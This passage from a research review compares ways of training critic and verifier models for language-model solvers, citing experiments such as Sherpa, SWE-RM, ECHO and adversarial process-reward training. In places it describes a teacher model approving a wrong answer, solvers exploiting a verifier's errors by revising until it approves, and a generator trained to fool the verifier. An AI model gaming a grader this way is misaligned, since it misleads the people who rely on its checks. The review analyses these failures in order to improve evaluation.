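With only one problem, variety among the solutions has to come from the solvers or from repeated sampling. This is close to the opposite of SCRIT, where the problems already provided plenty of variety. The two results are compatible if a pool of solvers mainly makes up for a narrow set of problems. But the experiment can't establish this, because the choice of problem mattered about as much as the choice of solvers. When Wang and colleagues used the same ten solvers on three other problems, the averages were 37.9, 38.7 and 36.3, no better than those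 from a single solver on the sail problem. Using all four problems together gave 40.1, above the single-problem average but below the 42.2 from the best problem.

They suggest that the sail problem works well because it is moderately difficult and produces a balance of right and wrong solutions. The same balance could explain part of the ten-solver result. A strong solver such as Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus may get the problem right nearly every time, leaving few mistakes to criticise, while a mixture of solvers produces a more even mix of right and wrong solutions. They don't report how many solutions in each set were right, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the variety of solvers and how much from this balance.

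A higher score here doesn't mean that the model became a better critic either. In the training example the researchers print, the student takes the cube root of 2048 to be 12, although it is about 12.7. The teacher approves the answer after a check whose result it reports as 32 when it should be 27. A model trained on such examples could learn to reason at greater length and check its work, and so solve more problems, while also learning to approve wrong answers.

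### Sherpa: one student model with different demands

The strongest result in favour of a pool comes from *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a teacher model to help a weaker student model solve mathematics problems. The teacher can send up to ten messages before the student attempts the problem. The reward is the student's success rate after the lesson minus its success rate without one, each estimated from eight attempts. This is the same kind of reward as a refinement gain, although the teacher holds a conversation instead of commenting on a finished answer.

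Every student is the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, and students differ only in which messages reach them. A judge model reads each message and blocks it if it reveals the final answer or doesn't suit the student's type. For example, one type accepts only messages that break the problem into subgoals, and another accepts only comparisons between approaches. A student with no preference accepts any message that doesn't reveal the answer. When the judge blocks a message, the teacher receives a scripted reply with the reason, such as a request for a step-by-step plan.

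The researchers trained one teacher on four types of student together and four more teachers on one type each. All five started from Qwen3-8B and trained for 1,500 updates, so the pooled teacher had on average a quarter as much practice with each type as the teacher trained on that type alone. They tested the teachers on these four types and on three held-out types, which required one each of an explanation of why a step is valid, a demonstration of one new step, and a check by another method. The table gives the students' success rates.

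| Type of student in training | Four training types | Three held-out types | Held-out type: one new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained teacher) | 49.1 | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| No preference | 54.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Diagnosis of the last attempt | 65.5 | 55.4 | 46.2 |
| Subgoals | 74.5 | 59.9 | 40.8 |
| Comparison of approaches | 62.9 | 55.1 | 46.0 |
| All four | 72.0 | 65.1 | 51.8 |

On the held-out types, the pooled teacher beat the best single-type teacher by 5.2 points and the average one by 10.4. On the training types, it was 2.5 points behind the teacher trained only with the subgoal student. A small loss on familiar students and a larger gain on new ones is the trade-off one would hope for from a pool.

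The pooled teacher's gain over the subgoal teacher came mostly from one held-out type, the student who wanted one new step demonstrated. The pooled teacher was ahead by 11.0 points with that student, by 4.0 with the student who wanted reasons, and by only 0.6 with the student who wanted a second method. With the first student, all four single-type teachers did worse than the untrained teacher, and only the pooled teacher did better. Training with one type of student seems to have made the single-type teachers settle on a teaching style that this student rejected.

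The choice of a single partner also mattered much. The subgoal teacher did better than the other three single-type teachers, even with the students those teachers had trained with. For example, it raised the attempt-diagnosis student to 79.2%, compared with 72.5% for that student's own teacher. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the matched critic did best. Xu and colleagues think that breaking a problem into subgoals is very helpful to this student model. Training with the no-preference student instead would have produced almost no gain on the held-out types, so part of a pool's value here is that it protects against choosing a poor partner.

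The pooled teacher also did best on MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark that does not use the artificial students. The benchmark's reward model rated the pooled teacher's replies above those of human teachers 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% to 73.4% for the single-type teachers. The subgoal teacher, which helped the students most of the four, scored only 67.0%.

SCRIT varied the mistakes and had no separate reviser, while Sherpa used the same model to make the mistakes and varied how it takes advice. Together, the two results suggest that a pool is more useful for its revisers than for its errors, although the students' demands in Sherpa are much stronger than those of ordinary models. Xu and colleagues introduced the blocking because their student models preferred similar teaching strategies, even across model families and when prompted to behave differently. When they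 gave students the six preferences as instructions and had GPT-5.6-Luna teach with one strategy at a time, matching the strategy to the student's preference showed no clear advantage.

Real solvers may not differ enough in the style of advice that suits them for a mixed pool to help a critic much. They do differ in how large a change they can carry out, as in the martial-arts story, but Sherpa's students all have the same ability. A pool of solvers with different abilities could therefore teach a critic something this experiment didn't test.

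The scripted replies also make adaptation easier than it would be for most critics. A teacher whose message is blocked can read the student's complaint and try something else. Training with four types of student requires the teacher to pay attention to these replies, because a single style is enough only when there is one type. A critic that writes one critique of a finished answer gets no reply and can only guess what the solver needs. The pool's advantage is more likely to carry over to critics that advise an agent repeatedly, such as Caddie or the coding critics, because they can see how the agent reacted to earlier advice.

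### Adding a second model to the pool

None of these experiments increases the size of the pool one model at a time. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did so in *Divergent Paths*, but with a model that predicts whether an agent will succeed and writes no advice. Their predictor, Precog-RM, compares an agent's actions and their results with a few successful and failed attempts at the same task. They trained versions of it on attempts by one, two or three agents, for 10,000 rounds each, and tested them on new tasks.

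The measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares predictors on agents they had not trained with, and includes a matched predictor for each agent.

| Agent tested | Trained on one other agent | Trained on both other agents | Trained on this agent alone |
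|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768 and 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814 and 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763 and 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

The two-agent predictor beat both single-agent predictors for every held-out agent. Its lead over the better one averages 0.028, a little over half the gap to the matched predictor. The three agents come from different developers, so the held-out agent was never closely related to the others. No such comparison exists for Kim and colleagues' writing critics.

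The pools differed in the amount of usable data as well as in the variety of agents, but Gill and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety alone because every pool drew on the same set of tasks. They trained only on tasks where an agent had at least eight successes and eight failures in 50 attempts. On the function-calling benchmark, GPT-5-mini met this condition on 36 tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 93. Adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT-5-mini's therefore added new tasks as well as a new agent, and made the pool of attempts about 3.6 times as large, although the number of training rounds stayed the same. A pool of two agents with half as many attempts from each, on tasks that both sometimes fail, would separate the effect of variety from the effects of new tasks and more data.

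Before scoring a new agent's attempts at a task, the predictor also sees four of that agent's successes and four of its failures at the same task. A critic would normally have to advise a new solver without such examples. It would also have to find a useful change, as well as recognise that the attempt was going wrong.

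## What verifiers show about mixed training data

Researchers have compared training data from single solvers and from mixed pools more directly for verifiers than for critics. Like a critic, a verifier has to recognise mistakes made by many solvers, but it produces only a score, so solvers have no advice to interpret or follow. Experiments with verifiers can therefore show how the errors in a pool affect training, but not the effect of having its solvers revise their answers in response to critiques.

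### Own data, Claude's data and a mixture

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers for coding agents. Each verifier reads the full record of an agent's attempt to resolve a software issue, including the final code, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The researchers trained verifiers on attempts by the solver under test, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. They then scored 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using three measures:

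- AUC is the measure called AUROC in the Precog-RM experiment, the chance that a success outscores a failure. Here it pools all 16,000 attempts, so most comparisons are between attempts at different issues.
- Calibration error measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. The researchers sort attempts into ten bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of attempts in its bin. If attempts scored around 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.3.
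- Best of 32 is the percentage of issues resolved when the verifier picks the highest-scoring attempt at each one.

| Solver tested | Verifier's training data | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Own attempts | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Claude's attempts | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Own attempts | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0 |
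| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Claude's attempts | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Both | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2 |

Without a verifier, a single attempt succeeds 51.6% of the time for Flash and 67.0% for Max.

The Claude-only verifier is the test of transfer, because it was trained without data from either Qwen solver. It ranked attempts almost as well as the matched verifiers did. Its AUC was 0.007 lower for Flash and 0.001 higher for Max, and its best-of-32 score was 0.4 points lower for both.

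The mixture had the highest AUC for both solvers, but it included the tested solver's own attempts, so this result doesn't show that a pool helps with a held-out solver. Shum and colleagues also don't report how many examples each verifier in this comparison had. Their separate comparison of task sources is a reason to be cautious about small differences. A verifier trained only on tasks from SWE-rebench, the source used in the table above, reached an AUC of 0.814 for Flash and 0.774 for Max. If that verifier also used mixed solvers, its recipe was nearly the same as the mixture's, yet their AUCs differed by 0.010 and 0.023, respectively. The mixture's lead over the better single-solver verifier was 0.019 for Flash and 0.023 for Max.

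### How a better AUC can come with worse selection

For Max, the mixture had the best AUC and the worst selection score. The simplest explanation is chance, since selection scores of 70.2% and 71.0% differ by only four issues out of 500. But AUC and selection score can also disagree for a systematic reason.

Suppose a solver makes 32 attempts at each of two issues, and 24 succeed on the easy issue and 8 on the hard one. A verifier scores every attempt at the easy issue 0.75 and every attempt at the hard one 0.25. Its calibration error is zero. Its AUC is 0.75, counting ties as half, because most successes come from the easy issue and most failures from the hard one. But it gives all attempts at the same issue the same score, so using it to choose among them is no better than picking at random.

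Shum and colleagues found something similar with an older verifier they tested for comparison. Its AUC was 0.776 for Flash and 0.752 for Max, close to the figures in the table. But using it to select attempts resolved 51.2% of the issues for Flash and 65.4% for Max, slightly less than a single attempt would. It could read only 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and in Shum and colleagues' own test, this limit left seven out of eight attempts unscored.

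Calibration can change without much change in ranking. When the researchers varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, the calibration error for Flash rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. A mixture of solvers can alter calibration just by changing the proportion of successful attempts in the training data.

The difference between the measures matters when a verifier's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because then every attempt's score counts, not only the highest. Shum and colleagues trained an agent with each of two verifiers that had improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The agent improved steadily with the verifier whose AUC was 0.095 higher and whose calibration error was a third as large, but training with the other collapsed. The better verifier had learned from mixed solvers and the worse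 one from Claude alone, but their training data also differed in tasks and in the ratio of successes to failures, so the mixture may not explain the better result.

The final SWE-RM verifier was trained on about 100,000 attempts by Claude and two Qwen solvers, Flash and Max. On attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, a solver held out of training, it reached an AUC of 0.748 and a best-of-32 score of 48.8%. That score was 4.2 points higher than a verifier from the DeepSWE project achieved, while SWE-RM's lead was 8.8 points on Flash and 8.4 on Max. The smaller lead on the held-out solver could mean that part of SWE-RM's advantage was specific to the solvers in its training data. The variety of those solvers may not explain the remaining lead, because SWE-RM also had a longer context limit.

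### The earlier result from SWE-Gym

The older verifier in that comparison came from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where mixing appeared to matter much more. Their solver was a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model they had fine-tuned as a coding agent. It resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt, and a perfect choice among eight attempts would have resolved 37.8%. The table shows the results when verifiers trained on different data chose among attempts.

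| Verifier's training data | Best of 8 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts | Levels off at about 22% |
| The solver's own attempts | "Moderate but limited" improvement, with no figure stated |
| Both | About 27% |

The full mixture had 2,636 attempts, half of them successful. Of the successes, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude and 875 came from the solver itself. If the researchers used all the successes from each source and matched them with failures, the GPT-4o and Claude set had about 890 attempts, a third as many as the mixture. Its poor result could then come from having less data as well as from unfamiliar solvers.

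Shum and colleagues' later results make a shortage of data a more plausible explanation. Their verifiers generally needed more than 20,000 examples to keep improving selection as the number of attempts grew, and some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. In their larger experiment, training on Claude's attempts alone lowered selection performance by only 0.4 points. The fine-tuning method also mattered in SWE-Gym, where updating only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole verifier raised its best-of-8 score from 27.2% to 29.8%.

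### Scoring another solver's reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. To label a step, researchers often have a solver finish the solution from that point many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. The label therefore depends on the solver's ability, just as a critic's reward depends on the reviser's ability.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, had the same solver write the solutions and finish them 16 times from each step. If a share q of the completions is right, their label is

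(1/η) ln(1 − q + q e^η),

which gives more credit than q itself to steps from which only a few completions succeed. Suppose that a weak solver succeeds in 4 of 16 completions and a strong one in 12. With η = 2, the value used for one of their solvers, the same step gets 0.48 from the weak solver and 0.88 from the strong one.

Researchers trained 8-billion-parameter verifiers on one solver's data and used them to choose among another solver's answers. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

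| Solver in training | Solver tested | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same solver | 29.4 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same solver | 42.8 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

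The verifiers helped the stronger, held-out solvers, but less than they helped the solvers they had trained with. The best-of-64 gains, divided by each solver's share of wrong first attempts, were 17% and 19% for the matched solvers and 12% for both held-out ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifiers gave low scores to steps that the weaker solver could not finish but the stronger one could. They did not train a verifier on the stronger solvers' data, so the difference could also arise because those solvers' mistakes are harder to detect.

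Selection can also exploit a verifier's errors. Sixty-four attempts are more likely than four to include a right answer, but also a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. With a verifier trained on plain success rates, OpenMath2's accuracy peaked at 69.3% with 16 attempts and fell to 68.3% with 64. With a verifier that scored only whole solutions, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 53.4% over the same range, although accuracy kept improving with the solver that verifier had trained on. Accuracy can also fall with a familiar solver, as it did from 37.0% to 36.3% when a 1-billion-parameter verifier was used with the solver it had trained on.

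More examples from the same solver can solve only part of this problem. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates a verifier's error with a new solver into two parts:

score − q_new = (score − q_train) + (q_train − q_new).

Here q_train and q_new are the probabilities that the training solver and the new solver will finish correctly from the same step. More data can reduce the first difference, but the second would remain even if the verifier predicted q_train perfectly. Suppose q_train is 25% and q_new is 75%. A verifier that is perfect for the training solver would then score the step 50 points too low for the new one. Training on both solvers equally would move the score to 50%, which is 25 points off for each, unless the verifier can identify the solver from the text.

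*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that existing process reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker solvers and harder problems. Further training to calibrate the scores removed most of this bias. A developer may therefore be able to adapt a verifier to a new solver without rebuilding it with data from a larger pool of solvers.

### Does variety help with unseen solvers?

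In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one verifier on eight answers per problem, all from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another with four of the eight replaced by answers from the base version of the same model. They then used each verifier to choose among 4, 16 and 64 answers from three solvers. The average across these tests fell from 49.3% to 48.7% with the mixed data. This is evidence against adding answers from an earlier training stage just for variety, but a base model from the same family adds only a narrow kind of variety.

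Yuan and colleagues also tested two published process reward models, one trained on data from a Mistral solver and the other on data from a DeepSeek solver. Both averaged 49.1% across the test solvers, but with 64 answers to choose from, the Mistral-trained verifier was 5.0 points ahead on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 5.2 points behind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An average over test solvers can therefore hide differences that training on a pool of solvers might reduce. They did not test a verifier trained on both datasets.

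More recent work shows that training a verifier on one solver's outputs can be enough when the task provides something definite to check. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a method that learns small sets of Python checks from GPT-4.1's outputs and applies them to other models' outputs. The checks often transferred well, with gains of up to 54.4 points in F1, a score that combines the share of a verifier's flags that are correct with the share of relevant items it flags. Some transferred only weakly, and on ComplexFuncBench, a test of function calling, they produced no gain or a slight drop for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. A rule such as "the required field must be present" applies to every solver, unlike a prediction of whether a particular solver can finish a proof.

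### From scores to advice

The results about recognising errors should carry over to critics that write advice. In SWE-RM, adding attempts from another developer's model to a solver's own did little harm and may have helped the verifier separate good attempts from bad ones. SCRIT reported nearly equal results with one solver and with seven. A developer can therefore mix error sources with little risk, but should not expect a large gain.

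AUC and calibration are more relevant to most critics than best-of-32 selection, because a critic usually receives one answer and must decide whether to object. If its verdicts are badly calibrated for a new solver, it may cause that solver to change correct answers. Testing the critic on a sample of the new solver's answers would reveal poor calibration before anyone relied on its advice. None of the three measures shows whether the critic can find the faulty step.

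Exploitation of the critic's errors should carry over to any setting where a solver keeps revising until the critic approves. If a critic approves 10% of wrong answers and a solver submits five different wrong answers, the chance that the critic approves at least one is 41%, assuming its errors are independent. The chance could be higher with a strong held-out solver, because its wrong answers are harder to reject.

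Training a verifier on another solver's data does little harm, but the same may not be true of critics. A program's correct score depends on whether it passes its tests, regardless of which solver wrote it, while the value of a critique depends on which solver has to follow it. Process reward models are a closer comparison, since their labels depend on which solver finishes the solution, and their benefit shrank more with new solvers. But even they don't have to explain anything, and RefCritic's supervised stage showed that better judgement need not bring better advice.

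The verifier closest to a critic is in *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026). It writes an analysis of a coding agent's attempt before giving its verdict, although its reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the verdict. It judged 78% of attempts correctly, compared with the 66% it would have scored by approving every attempt. All its training and test attempts came from one solver, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Hu and Chong plan to add other solvers and to test whether the verifier can help recover a correct solution from a failed attempt.

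## Training on a solver that keeps changing

A single solver can also supply variety, because each version it passes through during training may make different mistakes and use advice differently. A developer can save answers from all these versions and train the critic on them afterwards, or train the critic alongside the solver so that it always works with the latest version. A third design trains the critic on errors from a generator, a separate model that learns to write mistakes the critic misses.

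Most of this work is meant to keep a critic or verifier useful to one solver as that solver improves. It was not designed to test whether the same training helps other solvers, though some of the results are relevant to that question.

### Answers saved during training

*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Mirror-Critique, which uses solutions saved throughout the solvers' training. The researchers used GRPO to train two solvers, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, compared each saved solution with a reference solution and wrote a step-by-step critique ending in a verdict. The researchers kept only critiques with the right verdict. Those critiques could still contain faulty reasoning, and when the researchers checked small samples by hand, they judged 77–80% of them accurate.

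They then trained a copy of each solver's base model to write these critiques without seeing the reference. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. The resulting verifier gives reasons for its verdicts. To use it, they had the solver write 16 solutions per problem and the verifier write 16 critiques of each solution. They then took a weighted vote over the answers, in which a solution counted for more if more of its critiques approved it.

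| Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.2 | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 61.8 | 63.0 |

The verifier improved on a plain majority vote by 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did not compare early attempts with late ones, or train a verifier on the final solver's attempts alone, so their results don't show that training on a range of versions caused the gain. They also tested each verifier only with the solver whose attempts it was trained on.

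A fair comparison of early and late attempts would also need the same share of right answers in both, since early attempts will usually contain more mistakes. Yang and colleagues had to balance their reinforcement learning data because the verifier learned to reject everything when about 75% of the solutions were wrong.

### ECHO and the evidence for stale critics

A critic is stale when its feedback has lost value because the solver has changed since the critic was trained. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for the cause in an agent's failures. They trained Qwen3-4B in four environments: online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). They took three checkpoints from each of the early, middle and late parts of training and ran them on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5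 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses with similar ones close together.

In shopping and search, the failures from each phase formed fairly compact clusters that moved as training went on. In the household and science tasks, the failures were more scattered and partly overlapped across phases. The plots show that the failures changed, but not by how much. Some of the change may come from the tasks, since a better agent fails mainly on the harder ones.

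Their method, ECHO, updates the solver and the critic from the same attempts:

1. The solver attempts a task and gets a score s₁.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques.
3. The solver attempts the task again once per critique, and each new attempt gets a score s₂.
4. One GRPO update trains the solver on the eight new scores, and another trains the critic on eight rewards calculated from them.

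In step 3, the solver's prompt contains the task and the critique but not the first attempt, so the advice has to make sense without it. The critic's reward is

r = ln((1 − s₁ + 0.1) / (1 − s₂ + 0.1)).

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives only 0.05. The larger reward at high scores is meant to keep the critic looking for small faults once the solver is nearly perfect. Within a group, s₁ cancels out, as R(y) did earlier, but the logarithm still gives extra weight to differences between high scores. The logarithm has no effect in ALFWorld, where a task either succeeds or fails, because GRPO's normalisation turns any two reward values into the same pair of advantages. When the reward was a plain difference in scores, Qwen3-4B's result fell from 90.03 to 86.69 on WebShop and from 82.88 to 78.55 on SciWorld.

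To test whether the critic needs updating, Li and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen critic. The table gives the trained solvers' scores.

| Solver | Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.5 |
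| Qwen3-4B | ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO without a critic | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 | 79.0 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by an average of 8.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 6.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper gives the Qwen3-4B drop as 9.25 points, which doesn't match its own scores. On SciWorld, both solvers did much worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the solver followed poorly targeted advice too closely in these long tasks.

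However, they don't say that they trained the critic before freezing it. If they froze the starting model, the table compares a trained critic with an untrained one and gives little evidence about whether a trained critic goes stale. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic began well and fell behind later. A stale critic could explain this, but so could an untrained one that catches crude mistakes but misses subtle ones.

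A better test would be to save a critic halfway through training and compare it with the final critic on both the halfway solver and the final solver. If the halfway critic did better than the final critic with the halfway solver but worse with the final solver, it would have gone stale. If the final critic did better with both solvers, the halfway critic was just less well trained.

Li and colleagues show that a critic can stay useful if it keeps training. Early in WebShop training, a second attempt gained 6.54 points with a critique and 0.81 without one. Late in training, it gained 7.54 points with a critique and 0.23 without. The critiques also became more specific. A judge model classed 62% of the early WebShop critiques as general guidance, but only 9% of the late ones. The share it classed as fine-grained rose from 13% to 42%.

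The solver also got better at revising. It fixed the problem named in the critique about 75% of the time early in the WebShop training and 95% late. A critic trained alongside a changing solver therefore practises with revisers of different skill, which a collection of saved answers can't provide. But the solver may have improved partly by learning this particular critic's way of giving advice, and a pair that trains together could develop habits that don't work with other partners.

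Li and colleagues also compared ECHO with RCO, the method with a pool of four solvers. RCO averaged only 20.2 across the four environments, but this isn't evidence against pools, because RCO doesn't train the solver and an untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 7.8.

### Alternating rounds

Kim and colleagues alternate between training the critic and the solver over three rounds. In each round, they train the critic with the current solver on 2,000 prompts, then train the solver by DPO on 2,000 pairs of a first text and a preferred revision. For comparison, they trained a static critic on 6,000 prompts in one stage and then the solver on 6,000 pairs, so both versions used the same amount of data. This static critic is the matched critic from the WritingBench experiment described earlier.

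| Measure | Untrained solver | Static critic | Three alternating rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 72.33 | 75.96 | 76.72 |
| HelloBench, open-ended questions | 34.86 | 36.48 | 39.84 |
| HelloBench, long creative texts | 39.14 | 53.78 | 54.62 |
| Research reports: key points covered (%) | 71.93 | 75.21 | 76.14 |
| Research reports: key points contradicted (%) | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Research reports: quality | 81.89 | 82.63 | 83.15 |

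Alternation did better than static training on all six measures, though mostly by less than a point. The differences on HelloBench fall within the 2 to 3 point variation between repeated evaluations. Human readers saw a bigger difference. Three annotators compared texts for 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote which. The majority preferred the solver from the alternating rounds on 36 prompts and the statically trained one on 5.

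The alternating version's gain may come from the additional solver training rather than from updating the critic. Its solver trained three times instead of once, and in the second and third rounds it learned from revisions of its own newer, better texts, which could help even if the critic never changed. A run with three rounds of solver training and a critic trained only at the start would separate the two effects.

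### Old and new evaluators in DynamicRubric

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) comes closer to separating them, although its evaluator scores answers rather than advising the solver. For each prompt, the solver writes eight answers. The evaluator reads all eight and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A third, fixed model applies the criteria to every answer, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The solver then trains on these scores with GRPO.

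A criterion such as "Shows the calculation step by step" goes stale once the solver always meets it, because it no longer distinguishes one answer from another. If all eight answers meet every criterion, they get the same score and the group gives no training signal. The evaluator's reward is therefore the weighted average of p(1 − p) across its criteria, where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. A criterion met by four of the eight answers earns 0.25, and one met by all eight earns nothing.

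This reward alone could favour criteria that separate the answers by something irrelevant or give worse answers higher scores. To guard against this, a second reward depends on whether the same criteria, applied to a fixed list of seven ranked answers, produce scores that follow the ranking.

The experiment starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B. The evaluator trains on the original solver's answers, and the solver then trains with that evaluator. At this point, the researchers made two comparisons:

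- They gave the evaluator more training, either on the original solver's answers or on the improved solver's. The improved solver's answers led to larger gains, while more training on the old ones could make the evaluator worse.
- They gave the improved solver more training, either with the old evaluator or with the one updated on its own answers. The updated evaluator led to larger gains on all four benchmarks of writing and conversation.

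The second comparison is better evidence of staleness than ECHO's frozen critic, because the old evaluator had definitely been trained. The updated evaluator had trained for longer, but that probably doesn't explain its advantage, because extra training on old answers helped little in the first comparison.

The first comparison does not show whether the improved solver's answers helped because they came from the current solver or only because the evaluator had not seen them before. The evaluator had already trained on the original solver's answers, so answers from an unrelated model might have helped just as much. Adding such a model as a third option would directly test whether it is better to keep training on one solver as it changes or to add other solvers to the pool.

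### Errors written to fool the verifier

Many of a solver's accidental mistakes teach a critic little because the critic can already find them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to make useful mistakes on purpose. The generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to a mathematics problem, and the verifier, a process reward model, judges whether the rewritten step is correct. Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B.

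A rule-based checker decides whether the rewritten step is really wrong, by comparing its algebra, numbers and units with the original. The verifier earns 1 for a correct judgement and loses 1 for an incorrect one. The generator's reward depends on both the step and the judgement:

| Rewritten step | Verifier's judgement | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 |
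| Still right | Either | −1 |

The two models take turns training, with one getting five updates while the other stays fixed. Such contests can cycle, with each model undoing what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Juneja and colleagues reward both models for keeping their outputs varied and use an optimiser that takes the previous update into account. Without these two measures, a solver guided by the verifier scored 67.2% instead of 73.0% on JEEBench, a set of hard exam problems.

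One example shows how the generator's mistakes changed during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the numbers on all odd faces double, and if it is even, the numbers on all even faces halve. The problem asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a probability of 2/6 following an odd roll and 1/6 following an even one, but then took the plain average and got 1/4, which is plausible but wrong. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

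Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier with four solvers from other developers, two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Gemma 3 models from Google. The solver could try each step up to five times under the verifier's guidance. They report that accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher than with ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier verifier, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, whose problems differ from those in training. Averaging the scores they list for each benchmark gives smaller leads, 2.3 points overall and 3.1 points on JEEBench. The same calculation gives a lead of 5.2 points on OlympiadBench but puts the new verifier 0.9 points behind on MATH-500, the benchmark most like the training problems.

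These gains are with unrelated solvers, on which no other method in this section was tested. They don't show how much the contest contributed, though, because ReST-MCTS gets its training labels in a different way. A verifier trained with a generator that never improved would be a closer comparison.

The generator's limits also seem to carry over to the verifier. The verifier often missed cases where a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, GPT-OSS-120B applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator is bad at writing such mistakes. They propose using several generators that specialise in different errors, which would amount to a pool.

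In another experiment, they replaced the generator, the verifier or both with Llama-2-13B. Replacing both raised accuracy by about 3.8 points, and replacing the generator helped more than replacing the verifier. They attribute this to the generator's size. But Llama-2-13B is also an older model with different training, so some of the improvement may come from the different mistakes it makes.

### Forgetting earlier mistakes

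A critic that always trains with the latest solver no longer encounters the mistakes of earlier versions, and may lose the ability to deal with them. This matters little while the critic is used with that same solver, unless the solver starts making the old mistakes again. It matters more when the critic is used with a new solver, which may be weaker or have different faults.

The pooled objective described earlier can treat each version of the solver as a separate member of the pool. Training on only the latest version sets the weights of all the others to zero, so nothing in the objective stops the critic from becoming less useful to earlier versions.

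In the earlier example, local fixes suited the weak solver and rewrites suited the strong one. If the weak solver is an early version of the strong one, a critic trained alongside it will switch from local fixes to rewrites. The critic's success rate with the early version and similar solvers then falls from 60% to 20%.

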